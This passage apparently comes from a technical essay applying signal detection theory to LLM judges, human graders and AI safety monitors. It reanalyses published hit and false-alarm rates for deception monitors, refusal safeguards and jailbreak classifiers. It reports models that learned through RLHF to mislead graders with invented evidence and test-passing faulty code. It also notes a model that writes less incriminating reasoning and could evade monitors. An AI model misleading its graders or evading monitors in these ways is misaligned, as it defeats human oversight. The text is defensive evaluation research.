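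### Remedies for each fault

If a judge is sensitive but too strict or too lenient, the simplest remedy is to ask for a score and choose the cut-off afterwards. Apollo Research (2026) recommends severity scores for monitors partly because they let the user set the boundary, which a yes-or-no verdict leaves to whoever builds the monitor. The scale has to be fine enough to offer a suitable cut-off, and GPT-5's 20 values might be too few.

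Rewording the prompt is a less precise way to move the threshold, because the size of the shift is hard to predict and sensitivity may change too. It seems wise to test any new wording on both good and bad outputs, including some that are hard to classify.

Strictness can also be changed by varying how many judges must object before an output counts as invalid. Suppose each of 14 judges catches 25% of invalid outputs and flags 4% of valid ones, with independent errors. A majority vote would catch only about 1% of the invalid outputs, because lenient judges rarely object in large numbers. Requiring four objections would catch 48% of the invalid outputs and flag 0.2% of the valid ones.

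Real judges share many of their errors, so the gain is smaller. AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, summarises the feedback study in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*. It reports that the largest error in the judges' estimates of the share of valid feedback was 17.6% without a remedy, 14.8% with majority voting and 2.8% when four objections out of 14 were enough to reject feedback. However, misses and false alarms can cancel out in such an estimate. *Beyond Consensus* notes that the judges' poor recognition of invalid feedback still limits the accuracy of the four-objection rule.

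A judge that reacts to irrelevant text may do better without it. Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the assistant's account before the overseer reads it. For Qwen, removing the account and adding labels worked best of the remedies their data cover. Its false-alarm rate was 96% with the fullest account and no labels. Adding labels alone reduced it to 65%, removing the account alone reduced it to 58%, and doing both reduced it to 25%. But an account may contain clues to a hidden error, so a developer should check that removing it doesn't lower the hit rate.

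To correct for a judge's preference for one position, evaluators should show it each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if it chooses the same answer both times. This would turn nearly all of Llama's false preferences into ties. It wouldn't make Llama better at detecting a missing point or remove the smaller Qwen's consistent preferences for one wording.

Fixing low sensitivity requires better evidence or a better judge. Labels, reference answers and direct comparisons can all supply evidence that a judge lacks. If these don't help, changing the threshold will only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

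People who only need to know how often a model fails can sometimes keep a poor judge and correct its estimate of the failure rate. The regression method in *Beyond Consensus* reduced the largest error to 1.2%, using human labels for the feedback from five models. The labelling took about 200 hours, according to AICET. Like the correction Lee and colleagues describe, the regression method improves the estimate for a model as a whole but does not make the judge's verdicts on individual answers more reliable.

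## Human graders: ability, suspicion and disagreement

Evaluators measure the same two quantities, sensitivity and response bias, in people as in language-model judges, but they have much less data on human graders. If a model judge is too strict, a developer can reword its prompt and rerun the whole test. People can rarely grade the same thousand outputs twice, and they bring knowledge, habits and expectations that nobody wrote down.

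Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to study human oversight, which they argue is effective only if people can reliably detect a system's inaccurate and unfair outputs. They describe how the task, the AI system and the person influence sensitivity and response bias. A forum proposal, *Can we trust the judge*, would apply the same theory to people who judge debates between AI systems.

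Scoring graders on how well they detect unfairness takes an extra step, because someone has to choose a standard of fairness before counting hits and false alarms. A grader who holds a different standard will seem to have low sensitivity, however carefully they read.

It isn't obvious in advance whether a given influence will change d' or c. With experience, graders might learn what errors look like, which would raise d', or they might only become more suspicious, which would lower c.

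### How AI recommendations move the threshold

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested how the form of an AI's help affects people's decisions. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. Everyone judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without. One group had no help, and the other four got help based on GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time.

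The signal in this experiment is a theme that is present, not an AI error. A negative change in c means people became more willing to say "present".

| Help from the AI | Change in c, compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with a tool for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

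Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller call the change in c a "hidden bias", because someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed it.

The bias isn't necessarily harmful. Without help, c was 1.16, which means people were very reluctant to report a theme. A person with a c of 1.16 and a d' of 1 would find 25% of the themes that were present and report 5% of those that weren't. Lowering c by 0.34 would raise these rates to 37% and 9%. That change would be harmful in the criminal investigation that Benk and Miller use as their motivating example, but helpful if missing a theme were worse than reporting one that wasn't there.

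Benk and Miller think that recommendations lower the amount of evidence people require. Alternatively, people may sometimes have copied the AI. If GPT-4 said "present" more often than these reluctant participants did, copying it would lower their measured c without changing how they weighed the words themselves. Analysing the puzzles separately by the AI's recommendation would help distinguish the two explanations. When the AI said "absent", a lower standard of evidence should still produce more "present" answers, whereas copying should produce fewer.

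The result for d' is also less certain than the result for c. Both are calculated from the same two z-scores, but d' is their difference and c is half their sum with the sign reversed, so the sampling error of d' is about twice as large. The standard errors for the changes in c were 0.06, so those for d' were probably about 0.12, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±0.24. The study could therefore have missed a 0.2 drop in d' caused by a recommendation. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation improved its d' most between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, but it also spent the most time on each puzzle (48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 for the group with a bare recommendation).

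Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d' but a similar c. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the bias as novices. But a similar c means only that knowledgeable participants had about the same threshold on average. Whether they were equally susceptible depends on whether a recommendation moved their threshold as far as it moved other people's. The participants were also all lay people, so the result may not apply to professionals.

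### Experts checking an AI's scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied people looking for AI errors, which is closer to a grader's job. EduPanel is an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on aspects such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with each score.

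Dong and colleagues replaced some of the scores with ones at least two points away. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that some errors were planted. The analysis compares 26 planted errors with 80 unaltered scores that were within a point of a reference score.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct scores. This gives a d' of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, so the experts were moderately sensitive and reluctant to flag. With a neutral threshold and the same sensitivity, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and flagged 29% of the correct scores.

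The ratings can also be used to check the equal-spread model. A d' of 1.13 implies an AUROC of 0.79, and Dong and colleagues calculated an AUROC of 0.77 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.80) from all five grades. A coarse scale tends to lower the measured AUROC slightly, so the two values agree well.

The catch rate rose with the size of the error:

| Size of the planted error | H | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
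| 2 points | 29% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.41 | 0.58 |

(The d' and c values use the overall false-alarm rate of 10%.)

The experts' threshold is 1.28 in every row when measured from the mean for correct scores. They seem less reluctant as the errors get larger only because c is measured from a midpoint that moves with the evidence.

These values may overstate how well experts would detect natural errors, because Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video or on which the experts had no clear consensus. In one natural error, a biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of the cell cycle. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched it without AI help, but EduPanel detected the mistake. One expert commented that they didn't know enough about the subject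 to judge. A lower threshold would not help someone who lacks the relevant knowledge, because the wrong explanation looks no more suspicious to them than a right one.

### Rejecting good advice and bad advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people made decisions with AI advice. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets.

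When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Berger and colleagues treat correct advice as the signal. If wrong advice is the signal instead and rejection is the flag, H is 80% and F is 66%, which gives a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63. The negative c means that people tended to reject the AI's advice, and the low d' means that they were poor at telling wrong advice from right.

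This describes only the cases where people disagreed with the AI, about a third of the total. People rarely reject advice that matches their own opinion, and Berger and colleagues assume in their model that they never do. On that assumption, people rejected about 45% of wrong advice and 18% of right advice. The 45% comes from the 23% of cases where the AI was wrong. People disagreed with it in just over half of these (13% of all cases) and rejected its advice in four-fifths of those disagreements. Over all cases, c is about +0.52 and d' is about 0.8. Whether people look too suspicious of AI advice or too trusting depends on whether the analysis includes the cases where they already agreed with it.

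Berger and colleagues compare this arrangement with one in which nobody sees the AI's answer before deciding. If the first person and the AI disagree, a second person judges independently, and that judgement is final. The second arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. Berger and colleagues attribute the gain to the fact that people can't tell right advice from wrong well enough and accept too little of the advice they get.

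The pooled figures suggest that the second fault matters more. When the AI disagreed with the first person, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and against it 47% of the time when it was wrong. By the same conversion, d' is about 0.48 and c is about +0.31. So the second person was hardly better at telling right advice from wrong, but opposed the AI much less often, which improved accuracy because the AI was right in about three-fifths of the disagreements. Results differed between tasks, however. On book reviews, where people and the AI were both very accurate, Berger and colleagues found that advised people could have caught up only by discriminating much better.

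### Judging lies

Psychologists have studied human lie detection for much longer than AI oversight. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges, who had no special training or aids, saw or heard strangers and decided on the spot whether each was lying.

The judges told truths from lies correctly about 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but less than 48% of the lies. Psychologists call this tendency to believe people truth bias. If lies are the signal, these rates give a criterion c of about 0.17. The average d' across 207 groups of judges was 0.24.

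Correcting the judges' truth bias would hardly have raised their accuracy. With a d' of 0.24 and equal numbers of lies and truths, the highest possible accuracy is 54.8%, and the judges in those groups averaged 54.5%. Their main problem was low sensitivity, even though truth bias is the more noticeable pattern in the results.

In studies where judges recognised more of the lies, they tended to recognise fewer of the truths, with a correlation of −0.53. Bond and DePaulo conclude that results varied between studies mostly because some groups of judges were more suspicious than others, not because some were better at telling lies from truths.

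Professional experience made little difference to sensitivity. In 20 direct comparisons, police officers, judges, auditors and other presumed experts were no better than other people at classifying the same statements. The estimated difference was −0.025 standard deviations (95% interval −0.105 to 0.055). Across the whole literature, experts believed 52% of statements and non-experts 56%, but this gap was smaller and not significant in the direct comparisons.

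Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, used signal detection theory to separate ability from bias in police judgments of deception. They compared experienced investigators with college students, some of whom had been trained. Neither training nor experience affected how well people told true denials from false ones, but both appeared to make them readier to see deception. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) call this an "investigator bias". They add that the detectives were no more accurate than the students, but were more confident and more likely to take a truthful suspect for a liar.

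This evidence doesn't show that people checking AI outputs have a d' of 0.24. Bond and DePaulo note that the judges had no time to gather more information, whereas people outside the laboratory usually discover lies later, through physical evidence or other people. A grader who can run a program or open a cited article has evidence that the judges lacked. The findings are more useful for deciding how to test training. A course that teaches graders to expect deception may raise their hit rate without making them any better at recognising it, so the test needs honest outputs as well as deceptive ones.

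### Recognising an AI teammate

People can also have low sensitivity when useful evidence is available. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, had 786 people work on tasks in small groups over text chat. Some teammates were AI agents, and the participants had to identify them afterwards. Participants labelled 31.7% of the AI agents and 27.6% of the humans as AI. The d' was 0.12, with an interval that includes zero. Yet a computer could classify the teammates accurately from how they wrote, so the participants evidently missed or misread the cues.

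Yan and colleagues describe a "slight" tendency to say "human", based on a β of 1.065. But β is e^(c × d'), so it is always close to 1 when d' is close to zero, however strong the bias. The same hit and false-alarm rates give a c of about 0.54, which indicates a more than slight bias. Part of this bias comes from counting "not sure" answers as failures to say "AI". Excluding them lowers c to about 0.38 and leaves d' at about 0.12. Studies of people who can barely do a task should therefore report c or the hit and false-alarm rates.

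The study also calculates d' for each participant and concludes that nobody was much good at the task. The 786 participants made 1,572 judgements, only about two each. That is too few to distinguish a skilled person from a lucky one, and each person's d' depends heavily on the correction for extreme rates. The pooled d' shows that people were poor at the task on average, but a minority could still have been good at it.

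### When bad outputs are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), an experiment modelled on luggage screening. Observers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

The main cause seems to be response bias. In a 2007 series of experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that a shift in the criterion could explain the effect without a change in sensitivity. If d' stays the same, a rise in misses from 7% to 30% means that c increased by about 0.95 and that false alarms became less common. Part of the shift is reasonable, since it makes sense to require more evidence when targets are rare. An ideal observer with a d' of 3 who cared equally about both errors would raise c by about 1.5. But airport screeners and people who check for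 dangerous AI behaviour don't care equally about both. Wolfe and colleagues mostly failed to change the criterion by giving observers reasons to adopt a better one. Short retraining sessions with many targets and full feedback did work, and the improvement lasted when targets became rare again and feedback stopped.

Sensitivity may also fall if people stop looking sooner, because they collect less evidence. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that the rarity of targets affects both how much evidence observers require before reporting one and how long they search before giving up. Stopping early could matter more with a long AI transcript than with a single image, because a grader who skims may never reach the incriminating line.

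Unlike a monitor with a fixed threshold, people behave differently when the base rate changes, so a test with equal numbers of bad and good outputs can overstate a person's hit rate at work. To learn how many rare errors a grader will catch, an evaluator should mix a few known bad outputs into the grader's ordinary work.

### Graders and a more persuasive model

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer and may teach a model to make its mistakes harder to see. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), with models that are now well out of date. The models answered questions about long texts and wrote computer programs, and people had a few minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that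 people approved rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

In the terms used here, that is a rise in the miss rate, with two possible explanations. The wrong answers may have come to look more like right ones, which would lower d'. Or all the answers, right and wrong, may have become more convincing, which would have the same effect as a more lenient threshold. Telling these apart requires the rate at which people rejected right answers as well as the miss rate.

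Suppose people missed 40% of wrong answers before the training and 64% afterwards, and rejected 15% of right answers before it. The false-alarm rate after training would then show what had changed:

| Explanation | F after training | d' before and after | c before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong answers became more convincing | 15% | 1.29 → 0.68 | 0.39 → 0.70 |
| All answers became equally more convincing | 5% | 1.29 → 1.29 | 0.39 → 1.00 |

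In the first row, c rises only because the midpoint has moved, and the graders require as much evidence as before. An evaluator who saw only the change in c might think the graders had become careless, when the model had become more misleading.

Wen and colleagues' examples point towards a loss of sensitivity. The trained models invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed people's simple tests. Both would make wrong answers specifically harder to recognise. But we can't tell from examples how much of the rise in misses these behaviours explain, and a general improvement in style could also have contributed.

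Telling graders to be stricter could restore the old balance of errors if all answers have become more convincing. But if wrong answers have become harder to recognise, it would mostly make graders reject more right answers.

### Why two graders disagree

Organisations often judge the quality of human grading by how often the graders agree. Graders can disagree because they have different thresholds or different evidence, and an agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these causes.

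Suppose two graders see the same evidence in every output. Both have a d' of 2, but one has a c of 0 and the other has a c of 1. They disagree whenever the evidence falls between their thresholds, which happens with 34% of bad outputs and 14% of good ones. If half the outputs are bad, the graders agree on 76% of all outputs.

Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement expected by chance. The first grader flags 50% of outputs and the second flags 26%, so independent verdicts at those rates would agree half the time. Kappa is therefore

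(0.76 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.52

Both graders would rank the outputs in the same order of suspicion, even though many researchers would call their agreement only moderate and suspect that one grader was unreliable.

Now suppose both graders have a d' of 2 and a c of 0, but the errors in their evidence are independent. For example, one might notice a false citation where the other notices a faulty calculation. They agree on 73% of outputs, with a kappa of 0.47.

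| | Same evidence, different thresholds | Independent errors, same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 76% | 73% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Outputs flagged | 50% and 26% | 50% and 50% |
| Disagreements in which only the first grader flags | 100% | 50% |
| d' after averaging their evidence | 2.00 | 2.83 |

The agreement figures are nearly the same, but the direction of the disagreements indicates their cause. If nearly all of them go one way, the graders probably differ in threshold and need a common rule. If they go both ways about equally, each grader may be noticing things the other missed, and combining their judgements would help. In this example, averaging the evidence and using a neutral threshold would raise accuracy from 84% to 92%. Real graders usually differ both in their thresholds and in what they notice.

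Kappa is also hard to compare between projects because it depends on the base rate. If only 1% of outputs were bad, the two graders with different thresholds would agree on 86% of outputs, but their kappa would fall to 0.25.

High agreement doesn't imply accuracy either. All 12 of Dong and colleagues' experts accepted the same mistake about DNA replication. After the experts saw EduPanel's scores, their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Where nobody had planted an error, their scores also moved closer to the reference scores. But people who all move towards the same adviser will agree more whether the adviser is right or wrong, so the rise in alpha alone doesn't show whether the advice was good.

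### Pooling verdicts and collecting ratings

Researchers who have only a few verdicts from each grader often pool verdicts across graders, which understates d' if the graders have different thresholds. For the two graders with the same evidence, the pooled rates are 67% and 9%, which give a d' of 1.78 instead of 2.

This happens because both graders' operating points lie on the same ROC curve, and pooling equal numbers of verdicts from each gives the midpoint of the straight line between them. The curve bows upwards, so the midpoint is below it, on the curve of a less sensitive detector.

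When graders' thresholds are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the pooled d' equals the true d' divided by √(1 + s²). Dong and colleagues pooled the results of 12 experts, so their d' of 1.13 is probably a little low. If the experts' thresholds had a standard deviation of 0.5, their typical d' would be about 1.26.

Calculating d' for each grader avoids the problem, but each person must grade enough outputs. With 26 errors and 80 correct scores, one expert's d' has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.6, assuming hit and false-alarm rates like the group's. Averaging the 12 experts' values is reasonable, but a ranking based on them would mostly reflect chance. A statistical model that gives each grader a separate d' and threshold, but estimates them all together, makes better use of small samples.

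Asking graders for a confidence rating with every verdict makes it easier to see whether they differ in threshold or ability. The two graders with the same evidence disagree on 24% of their verdicts. If they rated their suspicion on a fine scale, each would have an AUROC of 0.92 and their rankings would match perfectly. The evaluator would then know that the graders need a common cut-off, rather than more training, to resolve the disagreement.

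Ratings need the same care as verdicts, because people use scales differently. One grader's 70 may mean the same as another's 90. If an evaluator pools the ratings before calculating the AUROC, some of a cautious grader's ratings of bad outputs will be compared with a confident grader's ratings of good ones. It is better to calculate the AUROC separately for each grader and then average the results.

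For the same reason, a project shouldn't settle disagreements by siding with whoever is more confident. In Meissner and Kassin's study, that rule would often have favored the detectives over the students, though the detectives were no more likely to be right. An evaluator can instead use the variation in confidence within one person's ratings. If a grader's confident verdicts are correct more often than their hesitant ones, the hesitant ones are worth sending to a second person.

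## What evaluations report and what they should report

Academic papers on monitors often contain enough data to work out both sensitivity and response bias. For monitors on widely used models, outsiders depend on the figures developers publish in system cards and safety papers, which often leave one of the two unknown.

### Published figures for five detectors

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give figures for several detectors. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table gives the headline figures for five detectors. A safeguard that refuses requests counts as a detector here, and a refusal counts as a flag.

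| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Basis for the threshold | Share of bad examples in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: deception monitor | 84% | not given | 81% | not given | not given |
| GPT-5: monitor for dangerous biology | 84% | not given | 65% | a high hit rate | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra: monitors of its reasoning | combined in g-mean² | combined in g-mean² | not given | not given | varies by test |
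| GPT-6 Astra: refusals in a test by SecureBio | 82.9% | 4.7% | not given | not given | not given |
| Claude: Constitutional Classifiers++ | successful attacks per 1,000 attempts | at most 0.05% | not given | flagging 0.1% of a public set of chats | does not apply |

Only SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gives both rates for the same test. No headline figure comes with an ROC curve or an error rate for the labels, although OpenAI's Astra card describes some cases where the monitor disagreed with the grader that supplied the labels.

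A verbal description of a threshold can be ambiguous. OpenAI writes that it set "conservative" thresholds on the misalignment monitor for Astra's outside users. In signal detection theory, a conservative detector is reluctant to flag, but people who work on safety often use the word to mean quick to flag. Reporting the false-alarm rate would show which meaning OpenAI intended.

### Precision without a base rate

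OpenAI estimated the precision and hit rate of GPT-5's deception monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations. OpenAI doesn't state what share were deceptive, so the two figures fit very different monitors:

| Deceptive share of the test set | Implied F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1.85 | −0.07 |
| 20% | 4.9% | 2.65 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 2.2% | 3.01 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 1.0% | 3.31 | 0.66 |

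Figures from real use narrow the range. The monitor flagged about 2.1% of GPT-5's responses in conversations representative of ordinary traffic, and about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier model. The flag rate includes all the false alarms, so F can't have been above 2.1% on GPT-5's responses. If H and F were the same in ordinary traffic as in the test, less than a tenth of the test conversations were deceptive.

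A reader can also check OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5 deceives less often than o3. With a hit rate of 84% and no false alarms, the true rates would be 2.5% for GPT-5 and 5.7% for o3. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would be 1.3% and 4.6%. If the monitor's hit and false-alarm rates are the same for both models, the conclusion holds and the flag rates understate the improvement.

The biology monitor is harder to assess. OpenAI built its test from borderline cases and from jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so both error rates are probably worse than in ordinary use. With a precision of 65%, d' would be about 1.1 if half the examples were bad and 2.6 if a tenth were. OpenAI also reports an F1 of 0.730, but F1 is calculated from precision and recall, so it adds no information to them.

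Some published rates are more precise than any grader is likely to be. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card estimates that 99.9534% of outputs will not violate OpenAI's harassment policy, which leaves a violation rate of 0.0466%. If an automated grader supplied the verdicts, as in the GPT-5 system card's tests of disallowed content, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% could account for every violation. Measuring that false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 190,000 harmless outputs with reliable labels.

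### Anthropic's classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version of their classifiers on real traffic in a "shadow deployment", where the classifiers' verdicts did not affect users. The classifiers flagged 0.05% of the traffic. Anthropic's website summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes this figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, and United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* calls it a false positive rate.

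Calling the flag rate a false-alarm rate does little harm here. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the true false-alarm rate is at most 0.05%, and the reported figure makes the classifiers look slightly worse than they are. But it isn't enough to calculate their precision, which would be 20% if 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the classifiers caught them all, but zero if no exchanges were harmful.

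Anthropic's figures for the first version of the classifiers came closer to a matched pair. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, so they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic puts the increase in refusals of harmless queries at 0.38 percentage points. Taking 95% as H and 0.38% as F gives a d' of about 4.3 for those attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the increase in refusals wasn't statistically significant, so F may have been lower and d' higher.

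The main robustness measure reported for the new version is the number of serious vulnerabilities that paid attackers found per thousand attempts. This isn't a hit rate, because the attackers learn from each failure and change their approach. It may be the better measure of robustness against people who are trying to get through, since a hit rate on past jailbreaks is a poor predictor of performance on future ones.

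Cunningham and colleagues also made their comparisons fair by holding the flag rate equal, which many evaluations don't do. They set the thresholds of the older system and of a new classifier that reads both sides of the conversation so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A difference in vulnerabilities should therefore reflect how well the systems discriminate.

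The counts are small, however. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older system and two in 226,000 on the new classifier. If the two systems were equally robust and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time. Attackers found one in 198,000 attempts on the final system, and the corresponding probability for its comparison with the older system is about 15%. The time attackers needed is additional evidence that the newer systems are more robust. They found four attacks on the older system that worked on every target question, taking an average of 27 hours for each. They found one such attack on the new classifier, which took 100 hours, and none on the final system in over 1,700 hours.

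Anthropic's final system screens all traffic with an activation probe and sends suspicious exchanges to a second, stricter stage. Google has also added probes to production versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Each stage of a two-stage system has its own operating point. In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, the first stage passed about 10% of traffic to the second. That would be an intolerable false-alarm rate for a classifier that blocked answers, but it is reasonable for one that only selects exchanges for further screening. A developer who reports results for the first stage alone should therefore explain what happens to the exchanges it flags.

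### Half as many flags

In a simulation, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continue 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work. A monitor rated 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's at severity 3 or higher. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short public summary of the Astra card, describes this as roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

According to the same overview, Astra is also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so the drop in flags may partly reflect misbehavior that the monitor missed. If false alarms were negligible and the two models misbehaved equally often, a fall in the monitor's hit rate from 80% to 37% would produce the same drop.

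A fall that large seems unlikely. The monitor also had the models' actions, and OpenAI argues that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating without any reasoning. In its tests, monitors given only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but monitors given both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra. Astra probably does misbehave less in this simulation, but estimating how much less would require the monitor's hit and false-alarm rates on each model, not just its flags.

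OpenAI measures monitorability with g-mean², which combines the hit rate and the rate of correct passes. A section added to the GPT-5 card in April 2026 plots both rates alongside g-mean². The main plot in the Astra card shows only g-mean², and the text mentions the separate rates where they explain a difference.

Readers could not have inferred those explanations from the combined score, g-mean², alone. One test gives the models coding tasks that they can't complete honestly and measures whether a monitor detects the cheating. When the reasoning is short, Astra scores worse than Sol, which OpenAI attributes mostly to where the monitor draws the line between cheating and normal work. When the reasoning is long, Astra scores better, but only because the monitor raises more false alarms on Sol, whose honest runs contain temporary hacks that look suspicious. OpenAI therefore doesn't consider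 the second result a meaningful improvement.

The UK's AI Security Institute also studied Astra before its release. It found that the model had become much better at reasoning without writing anything down and at controlling what it does write, both of which could help it evade monitors. The institute didn't test whether monitors catch Astra, so its results don't supply the missing rates.

### Why one score isn't enough

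SecureBio's test best shows, among these documents, what separate figures can add. It checked whether each model's safeguards refused harmful biology requests and allowed harmless ones. OpenAI's own biology test, which covers the model without its other safeguards, also gives both rates. The table counts a safe response to a severe request as a hit and an unnecessary refusal as a false alarm.

| Test and model | H | F | d' | c |
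|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% | 2.74 | 0.95 |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% | 2.62 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 1.1% | 3.87 | 0.35 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 2.2% | 4.89 | −0.43 |

Astra refuses more readily than Sol in both tests. In SecureBio's test, that seems to be the only difference, since balanced accuracy rises from 0.83 to 0.89 but d' is no higher. Assuming equal spreads, Sol's safeguards would refuse about 86% of the harmful requests if OpenAI lowered their threshold for refusing until they refused 4.7% of the harmless ones. In OpenAI's test, Astra is also better than Sol at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, although a d' of 4.89 depends heavily on a very small number of misses.

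The difference affects what OpenAI should do next. If users complain about unnecessary refusals and SecureBio's test is the better guide, making Astra's safeguards more permissive would lose most of the safety gain. If OpenAI's own test is the better guide, OpenAI has room to reduce both kinds of error compared with Sol. Neither set of test results includes the number of requests, so a reader can't tell how much of the disagreement could be due to chance.

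H and F at the threshold in use are the most important figures in any evaluation. They describe the errors users encounter, and anyone who has both can calculate d' and c. Most of the figures above leave out H or F. The view that only the threshold in use matters is therefore a reason to report both rates, and it doesn't support reporting F1 or g-mean² alone.

It also assumes a single threshold. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that seem risky, and vetted biologists and security researchers can apply for more permissive access, so the operating point differs between groups of users. Base rates differ too, since harmful requests are presumably more common among accounts that OpenAI has marked as risky. A figure for the standard setting doesn't apply to the others, but a curve describes all of them if the settings differ only in threshold.

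The sensitivity measure d' assumes that the underlying distributions are normal with equal spread, which nobody has checked for most monitors. In SecureBio's test, Astra's sensitivity is slightly lower than Sol's if the spreads are equal, the same if the slope of the z-ROC is 0.8, and higher if it is 0.6. Evaluations should therefore report the hit rate and false-alarm rate, which require no such assumption, alongside d', and should not use d' alone to rank two close detectors. The large difference between Sol and Astra is in the threshold, with c about 0.6 lower for Astra.

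Developers may also worry about helping attackers. OpenAI keeps some details of its safeguards out of the public card for this reason. Overall hit and false-alarm rates reveal much less than the monitor's instructions or its exact cut-off would. A very low hit rate for a named kind of attack would help attackers more, so a developer could reasonably show that figure only to an outside evaluator.

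### Disputed labels and few bad examples

One of two practical objections that are harder to answer is that nobody knows for certain which outputs are bad. In one of Astra's tests, which checks whether a model acted without a user's permission, OpenAI read the runs where the monitor had apparently missed something. Most of these apparent misses were disagreements with the grader that supplied the labels, for example about which file operation had needed permission.

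Wrong labels distort results most when false alarms are rare. Suppose a monitor flags 130 of 200 transcripts that people labelled deceptive and 12 of 1,000 they labelled honest. If 10 of those 1,000 were really deceptive and the monitor caught the same 65% of them, about half of the 12 apparent false alarms would be hits. The true false-alarm rate would be about 0.6% instead of 1.2%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 10% instead of 5%.

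It is better to re-read a random sample of each kind of transcript, without showing the readers the monitor's verdicts, and publish how many labels changed. Re-reading just the 12 false alarms would take an afternoon, but reviewing only the cases where the monitor and the labels disagree can only improve the monitor's apparent performance, because any label that changes will then match the monitor's verdict. Such a review also misses cases where both were wrong. OpenAI's check of the GPT-5 factuality grader had this weakness, since its staff inspected the disagreements between the grader and people.

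Every measure here depends on the labels, so disputed labels are no reason to prefer a single score over separate rates. With separate rates, readers can at least see which rate a given labelling error would distort.

The other practical objection is that serious misbehaviour is too rare to supply a test set. OpenAI's monitorability tests leave out some results with fewer than three bad examples, but even a monitor that catches three out of three could have a true hit rate as low as 29%, by the usual 95% interval. For a monitor that catches 30 out of 30, the lower limit is 88%.

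Honest transcripts are plentiful, so a developer with few bad examples can still measure the false-alarm rate (F) well. If the hit rate (H) comes from only a handful of staged cases, the developer should report it with its confidence interval, which will be wide, and describe where those cases came from.

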